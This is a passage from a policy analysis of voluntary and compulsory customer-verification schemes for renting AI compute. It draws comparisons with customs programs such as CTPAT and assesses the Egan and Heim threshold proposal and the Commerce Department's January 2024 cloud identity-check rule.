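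That 1 percent is hard to interpret because express carriers, which deliver parcels door to door, accounted for 81 percent of all incidents and aren't among the member types that GAO lists. Excluding those incidents, members' share could be as high as 5 percent.

CBP also counted members' incidents less fully than everyone else's. Its headquarters log left out incidents that field offices found or that members reported themselves. About four in ten of all recorded incidents involved counterfeit goods, but the log contains only two intellectual-property incidents involving members from 2020 through 2023, compared with 374 in 2024. By then CBP had started logging small trademark violations and chemicals used to make fentanyl, and the total number of logged incidents involving members roughly quadrupled in a year.

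Comparing carriers within each type of transport gives a different result. The shares below are rough because they combine two sets of records that may classify incidents differently.

| Type of transport | All incidents | Incidents involving a CTPAT carrier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial air | 21,636 | 888 | 4% |
| Commercial sea | 10,696 | 654 | 6% |
| Commercial truck | 4,475 | 306 | 7% |
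| Rail | 323 | 208 | 64% |

The rail figure may only reflect that member railroads carry most of the freight, so it doesn't show that they are dangerous. To compare members with outsiders fairly, CBP would need to know how many shipments each group handled. An incident also doesn't prove that the carrier did anything wrong, since smugglers can hide drugs in an honest company's cargo.

Fewer inspections can also make members look safer than they are. Suppose one container in 1,000 holds drugs, among members and outsiders alike. If customs opens 6 percent of outsiders' containers at random, it finds 60 drug shipments for every million containers. If it opens 2 percent of members' containers, it finds 20. Members appear three times as safe, although both groups carry drugs at the same rate.

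Even with perfect records, a low incident rate couldn't show whether CTPAT had made its members safer. Suppose 4 percent of members had incidents, compared with 8 percent of similar outsiders (an assumed figure, since GAO gives no rate for outsiders). The program might have halved the risk at every firm that joined, or firms that already had good security might have joined while the others stayed out. About half of members already met most of the criteria when they joined, so the second explanation must account for at least some of any difference.

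CBP could separate the two explanations by randomly choosing a small number of containers for inspection, at the same rate for members and outsiders. It could then check whether firms' records improved after they joined, compared with firms that joined later. If CTPAT makes firms safer, CBP should try to enroll more of them. If it mostly identifies firms that were already safe, the program is useful because it frees inspectors to examine everyone else.

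### Finding risky actors that never join

A program can help an authority find risky actors even if almost none of them join. Imagine that cloud providers have 10,000 customers, of which 100 are risky, and that only five of the risky ones join a verification program. How much the authority learns about the other 95 depends on how many legitimate customers join. (All the figures are assumptions.)

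| Legitimate customers that join | Risky customers that join | Customers outside the program | Share of outsiders that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no program) | None | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 5 of 100 | 8,015 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 5 of 100 | 2,075 | 4.6% |
| 90% | 5 of 100 | 1,085 | 8.8% |
| 80% | 80 of 100 | 2,000 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 95 of 100 | 1,985 | 0.3% |

If 80 percent of the 9,900 legitimate customers join, 1,980 stay outside with the 95 risky ones. That makes 95 of the 2,075 outsiders risky, or 4.6 percent. If only 20 percent join, 7,920 legitimate customers stay outside and the risky share is 1.2 percent, barely higher than with no program.

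Suppose investigators have time to examine 500 customers, chosen at random. With no program, they would find about five risky ones. If they chose only from customers outside the program, they would find about six with 20 percent participation and 23 with 80 percent. They would find none without investigating anyone, however many legitimate customers had joined.

Once vetting keeps out most risky customers, making it stricter does little to help investigators. Keeping out the last five risky customers would raise the risky share of outsiders only from 4.6 to 4.8 percent. Persuading another tenth of legitimate customers to join would nearly double that share. An authority that wants to find risky customers should make it easy for legitimate customers to join. It still needs good vetting, because any risky customer that gets in will face fewer checks.

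The last two rows show what happens when vetting is weak. If risky customers join at the same rate as everyone else, the authority learns nothing about a customer's risk from its membership. If they are more eager to join than others, as polluters may have been with Responsible Care, investigators would do better to focus on members.

Even in the 80 percent case, more than 95 percent of outsiders are legitimate. Some may be too small to recover the cost of joining, and others may not want to share their plans. Staying out could justify a closer look at a large order, but it would be a poor reason to refuse service.

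Customs programs usually enroll a small share of firms but a large share of trade. In Mexico, nearly all exporters were outside the program, so customs could have learned almost nothing about a firm from its non-membership. But the program could still help customs decide which shipments to inspect. A compute program should aim to cover most large orders, even if most customers never join.

### Renting chips in third countries

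The example assumes that customers outside the program stay where someone can check them. That assumption can easily fail in the market for AI chips. Until the November 2026 rule on rented chips, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one legally in another country.

Such a company would have gained little from early verification. Suppose an American provider had offered to cut verified customers' wait by a week, which was worth $140,000 to the start-up in the earlier example. The Chinese company would have had to disclose who owned it, and the provider might then have refused the order. If a data center in Malaysia offered the same chips at a similar price without asking who owned it, the company could keep its ownership private and still train its model. It would have joined only if the reward outweighed the whole risk of losing its supply.

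Overseas data centers had a similar reason to stay out, since questions about ownership could drive away Chinese customers. A program might therefore have attracted mainly operators that had no Chinese customers and posed little risk of this kind.

An outside option of this sort can undo the benefit of high participation. In the earlier case, 80 percent of legitimate customers join and 95 risky ones stay out. If 70 of those 95 rent from overseas data centers that don't take part, American providers are left with 25 risky customers among 2,005 outsiders, or 1.2 percent, the same share as when only 20 percent of legitimate customers joined. Investigators could check all of American providers' remaining outsiders and still miss most of the risky customers.

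The November rule narrows this outside option, but a company could still rent less than the licensing threshold, use chips that US rules don't cover, or try to obtain chips illegally. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and says that some of the chips may have been sent to China. He doesn't say how many Chinese companies rented chips abroad or how much computing power they used, so it isn't clear how many customers a voluntary program would have missed.

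### When is failure likely?

Failure is most likely under five conditions, and any one of them can be enough:

- Risky actors can get much the same service elsewhere without being checked. A larger reward then mostly attracts more honest customers.
- The verifier relies on what applicants say about themselves and rarely removes anyone, or it loses income when it does. Risky actors can then join for the good name.
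- Joining costs about the same for a small firm as for a large one. Thousands of harmless small firms stay out, and risky actors are hard to find among them.
- Nobody has the staff or legal power to check outsiders. High participation then produces a shorter list of customers to investigate, but no investigations.
- One actor can do most of the damage. A pollution program that reformed 95 of the 100 worst polluters would be a great success, but a compute program that stopped 95 of 100 people planning a catastrophic attack would still leave five who could carry one out.

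## Can voluntary rewards be combined with compulsory checks?

Voluntary rewards can be combined with compulsory checks if the law requires checks on large orders and the rewards go to customers that verify early or disclose more than they have to. The compulsory checks cover customers that would never volunteer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a different combination. Every American cloud provider would have to identify its foreign customers unless it ran an approved program to deter abuse. The terms of that exemption were so uncertain that many providers would have had little reason to seek it.

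### Three designs

| Design | Who joins | Who can still avoid it | What the authority must staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely voluntary program | Customers whose reward exceeds their compliance cost | Anyone who declines | Vetting and audits of members, and investigators for outsiders |
| Compulsory checks above a compute threshold, with rewards for verifying early or more fully | Every customer with a large order, and some smaller ones | Customers that split orders, hide their ownership or rent from providers outside the rule | A unit to update the threshold, handle reports and inspect providers |
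| Compulsory checks, with an exemption for providers that run an approved program | Every covered provider, by one route or the other | Customers of exempt providers that raise no suspicion, and customers of providers outside the rule | Specialists to judge each provider's program, and inspectors for the rest |

A voluntary program and a compulsory threshold lead investigators to different customers. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 cloud customers are risky, and investigators have time to examine 500. Suppose 200 customers, ten of them risky, place orders above the threshold. With a threshold, investigators examine all 200 and then pick 300 customers with smaller orders. With a voluntary program, if 80 percent of legitimate customers and 5 percent of risky ones join, investigators pick 500 at random from those who did not.

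| Design | Risky customers found | Of the ten with large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary program | 23 | 2 |
| Compulsory checks above a threshold | 13 | 10 |
| Compulsory checks above the threshold, and a voluntary program below it | 23 | 10 |

(The table assumes that investigators recognize every risky customer they examine, which is optimistic.)

With the threshold, investigators find fewer risky customers in total, because they have no way to narrow down the small customers, but they find all ten that are ordering the most compute. That is a good trade if the worry is someone training a powerful AI model, but a poor one if it is hackers, who can do a lot of damage from one cheap server.

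### Verifying early when the check is compulsory

A compulsory check also gives companies more reason to verify early. In the earlier example, verification cost a start-up $15,000 and each day of waiting cost it $20,000, so a voluntary check had to save three-quarters of a day to be worthwhile. If the law requires the same check before a large order, the start-up will have to spend the $15,000 anyway, so any time it saves by starting early is a gain.

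Start-ups that may never place a large order must still consider the cost of early verification. For a start-up with an even chance of placing one, verifying early would be worthwhile only if it saved at least three-quarters of a day, compared with a day and a half in a voluntary program.

Providers therefore don't have to offer customers much to verify early. Having the paperwork finished before the order arrives may be enough of a reward. A reward for disclosing more than the law requires has to outweigh the burden of doing so, as in any voluntary program. For example, a provider could approve a larger quota in advance for a customer that agreed to closer monitoring of how it used the chips.

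### Egan and Heim's threshold

Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme in 2023 that would be compulsory above a threshold of computation but offers no rewards. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a developer on that scale could easily afford an identity check.

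Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours, which they already record for billing, and set warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access. Providers would also report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as a company that wouldn't explain where its money came from.

The government would have to keep revising the threshold. Egan and Heim wrote that the compute required for training was doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, the largest training runs would become eight to 64 times larger in three years, and a threshold fixed in 2023 would soon cover companies far behind the leaders. That is a reason to raise it. But developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The right choice depends on whether the government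 wants to monitor the leading developers or everyone who can build a model of a given ability.

People can also stay under a threshold once it is published. When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs between accounts or days. AI developers would find splitting harder, because they prefer one large cluster with fast connections. However, a developer could train for a month with one provider, copy the unfinished model to another and carry on there. Each provider would see an order below the threshold. This is why Egan and Heim want providers to share information about customers.

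Egan and Heim would put a new unit in the Commerce Department in charge of the scheme. Banking shows that such a unit needs real powers. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. By 2024 the Treasury's financial-crime agency had a budget of $229 million and funding for 350 staff. A compute unit could be much smaller because it would follow far fewer customers, and they suggest that it could investigate some of them itself instead of relying on providers.

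### The January 2024 proposal

In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed identity checks with no threshold. Every American company that rented out computing infrastructure, and its resellers, would have needed a customer identification program that covered even free trials. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment. They would also have verified the identity of foreign customers, including anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it.

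The proposal was mainly a response to foreign hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and quickly move to new ones. It therefore covered small accounts that Egan and Heim's scheme would not cover. They had suggested combining the two, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough checks for those above their threshold.

Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department left the technical definition of those models for later.

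A provider could avoid the identity checks by running an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The program would set out warning signs of malicious activity, such as unusual account use or suspicious identity documents. Staff would look for these signs and respond, for example by contacting the customer or closing the account. Senior managers or the board would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to train staff, supervise resellers and keep the program up to date.

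The Secretary of Commerce would decide each request after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. A provider would have a better chance of approval if it voluntarily helped law enforcement and joined a consortium that shares data about threats.

An exempt provider would monitor its customers' behavior instead of verifying their identities. This makes sense for cyberattacks, which often leave traces such as odd traffic patterns, but less sense for AI training, because a group training a dangerous model may look like any other paying customer. The proposal dealt with part of this problem by keeping the AI-training reports compulsory for exempt providers. Each report had to name the customer and its ultimate owner and estimate the number of operations. Even an exempt provider would therefore have needed to identify its largest foreign AI customers.

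### Was the exemption worth having?

Providers liked the idea of an exemption before they saw the details. The department asked for comments in 2021 and received 21. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that many commenters hoped to avoid compliance costs by following a set of best practices, while others wanted no exemptions.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb called the requirements for a deterrence program "numerous" and "fairly stringent" in *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for hosting and cloud companies, told the US Department of Commerce that qualifying for the exemption would probably be more burdensome than doing the identity checks.

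One objection to the proposal was that a provider can't look for suspicious identity documents without collecting identity documents, which is the work the exemption was supposed to remove. The proposal listed suspicious documents only as an example of a warning sign, so a provider might have been able to skip that check, but it had no assurance that the department would agree.

The coalition's stronger complaint was about uncertainty. The proposal set no deadline for a decision and gave few standards for making one. It also let the department revoke an exemption at any time, with no process for appeal.

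To see how much this matters, suppose a provider would spend $1 million on an identity-checking system, the minimum that one coalition member estimated for a smaller company. Suppose it could instead bring its abuse monitoring up to the required standard for $600,000. If the department refused or revoked the exemption, the provider would have to pay for both. With a probability *q* of that happening, applying is worthwhile only if

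$600,000 + *q* × $1,000,000 < $1,000,000

The provider should apply only if *q*, the risk of failure, is below 40 percent. A company that already had a good monitoring team and needed to spend only $100,000 more could accept a risk of up to 90 percent. The exemption would therefore appeal most to providers that already monitored abuse well, which are likely to be the larger ones. If the coalition is right that the deterrence program costs more than the identity checks, no provider should apply, however likely it is to succeed.

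Most of the coalition's members are small and medium-sized businesses, so its comments are a poor guide to what Amazon, Google or Microsoft thought the exemption was worth. The coalition also had an interest in making the rule look expensive. The department estimated that identifying a customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition compared this with a survey in which banks put the cost of a customer review at $500 to $4,500. Banks have stricter duties than the proposal would have imposed, so the true cost probably lies between the two estimates.

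Some of the coalition's suggestions would have badly weakened the rule. For example, it wanted to let providers treat a customer as American if they signed up from an American internet address. Yet it also argued that identity checks would fail because attackers can easily hide their location.

### Who would run the exemption?

The department seems to have underestimated the staff it would need. It expected to spend $409,200 reviewing 500 notifications, which at its hourly rate pays for 4,000 hours, or about two full-time employees. But it also assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on every notification, which comes to 10,000 hours and just over $1 million.

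Even five employees would be few. The department thought the rule could affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, while the coalition pointed to a Census category with more than 17,000. CTPAT has about one employee for every 70 members. At that ratio, the department would need about 26 employees for 1,837 companies and about 240 for 17,000.

An exemption adds to this work because inspectors can check every identification program against the same list of minimum requirements, but they have to judge each deterrence program individually. If the department lacked the staff to do this well, it would have to either approve weak programs or keep good applicants waiting.

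### What happened to the proposal?

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the proposal or formally withdrawn it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI-training reports. The identity checks came from an order he had signed in January 2021.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips is a separate measure aimed at data centers overseas. Under the 2024 proposal, an American provider renting out servers in Virginia still has no general duty to identify its foreign customers.

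### Would customers go elsewhere?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that compulsory checks would push customers toward foreign providers, which might be less secure or more open to pressure from other governments. It cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. Attackers could use stolen identities or move to providers abroad that don't cooperate with the United States.

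Honest customers with small orders are more likely to leave than those with large ones. On the $2.2 million order in the earlier example, a $15,000 check adds 0.7 percent to the cost. A customer that went abroad to avoid it would lose money if the foreign provider charged even 1 percent more. But someone renting a server for $10 a month might leave rather than fill in a form. The objection is therefore much stronger against the 2024 proposal, which covered every account, than against a rule with a high threshold.

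A customer with something to hide would pay far more than 1 percent to avoid being identified. To stop customers from moving to countries with lighter rules, Egan and Heim would first try to persuade other countries with many data centers to adopt similar checks, keeping the threat of withholding American chips in reserve. They also left open whether to cover companies that train models on their own chips. If those companies aren't covered, a developer with enough money could avoid the checks by building its own data center.

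The November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, but a risky group with no links to China or another listed country could still do so without the kind of check Egan and Heim propose.

Another gap in the 2024 proposal was that it did not count American companies' overseas subsidiaries as American providers. A customer might have been able to avoid the checks by switching to its current provider's overseas subsidiary, unless that subsidiary was reselling its parent's services.

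### Small customers

Fixed costs favor large members, as they do in customs programs. A university lab that rented 64 H100s for two weeks at the Amazon price quoted earlier would pay about $128,000, and a $15,000 check would add 12 percent.

A university lab below the compute threshold is exempt from compulsory checks but may still want the rewards. A simpler tier would let it qualify with less evidence. For example, the university could confirm who was responsible for the project, and the cloud provider could approve up to 100 chips in advance. Anthropic's security program already works on this principle.

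The Commerce Department refused to exclude small companies from the 2024 proposal because attackers could use even a small provider to reach a larger network. This is a good reason to keep some checks on small accounts if the aim is to stop hackers, but a weaker one if the aim is to find people training very large models, since nobody can train one with 100 chips.

Subsidies would help customers that need the full check but can't easily afford it. Paying $15,000 each for 500 small customers would cost $7.5 million. If a simpler tier cut the cost to $1,000 each, the total would be $500,000, so it makes sense to simplify the check before subsidizing it. A provider could also refund the cost of the check when a customer placed its first large order. There is little direct evidence on whether subsidies would persuade cloud customers to verify, and they wouldn't help with customers that stay out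 to protect their privacy.

Customers in countries with poor documentation have a different problem, because money won't help if the records they need don't exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal included some sensible measures for them. It dropped a requirement for national identification numbers as too burdensome and let providers verify customers without documents. Providers would also have had to plan for customers who couldn't produce the usual papers and offer a remedy to legitimate customers who failed the check. But providers would have chosen their own methods and faced penalties for breaking the rules, so some would probably have found it easier to turn these customers away.

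Egan and Heim expect most companies to have the necessary ownership details already, because their banks ask for them. A verifier that accepted the same documents could keep costs down for any company with a bank account. This would be less useful to an informal research group that has never registered as a company.

Shared credentials could spare small customers from repeating the process with every provider. The 2024 proposal applied a similar idea to providers. A reseller could adopt a larger provider's identification program by agreement, and the data-sharing consortium would lend smaller companies its tools and expertise. Neither arrangement gave customers a credential they could use with other providers. Such a credential would be worth stealing because it would work with several providers, and the advisory committee had warned that identity checks would expand the market for stolen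 identities. Providers should therefore confirm who is using a shared credential before they accept a large order, even if this removes some of the saving.

### Is it fair to slow down everyone else?

An authority or provider can recruit members by making things worse for outsiders, as in the strategic delay that Bakshi and Gans modeled, but many of the people affected will have done nothing wrong.

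Delaying orders can also be an expensive way to recruit. Suppose 100 unverified customers each place a large order, and providers hold these orders for an extra week to encourage verification. Sixty verify to avoid the wait and 40 do not. If each day of delay costs a customer $20,000, the 40 lose a total of $5.6 million. Paying the $15,000 cost of verification for all 100 would take $1.5 million. The subsidy might not persuade the same 60 customers to verify, but the other 40 would not lose money to a delay.

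Some delay is justified because a provider needs time to find out who owns a new customer. A customer that verified earlier will therefore get its chips sooner. One test is whether the provider would still impose the delay if it had no program to promote. This test would allow three days spent reading ownership documents, but not a week in which nobody looked at the file.

Compulsory checks need the same discipline, because whoever does the checking can prevent a customer from legally getting compute. The government could set a deadline for routine decisions and require providers to explain refusals and hear appeals. It could also let customers start work while they wait. The 2024 proposal allowed providers to open an account with restricted permissions or closer monitoring before finishing verification. Under a similar rule, a start-up waiting for approval to use 10,000 chips could test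 its code on 100 of them.
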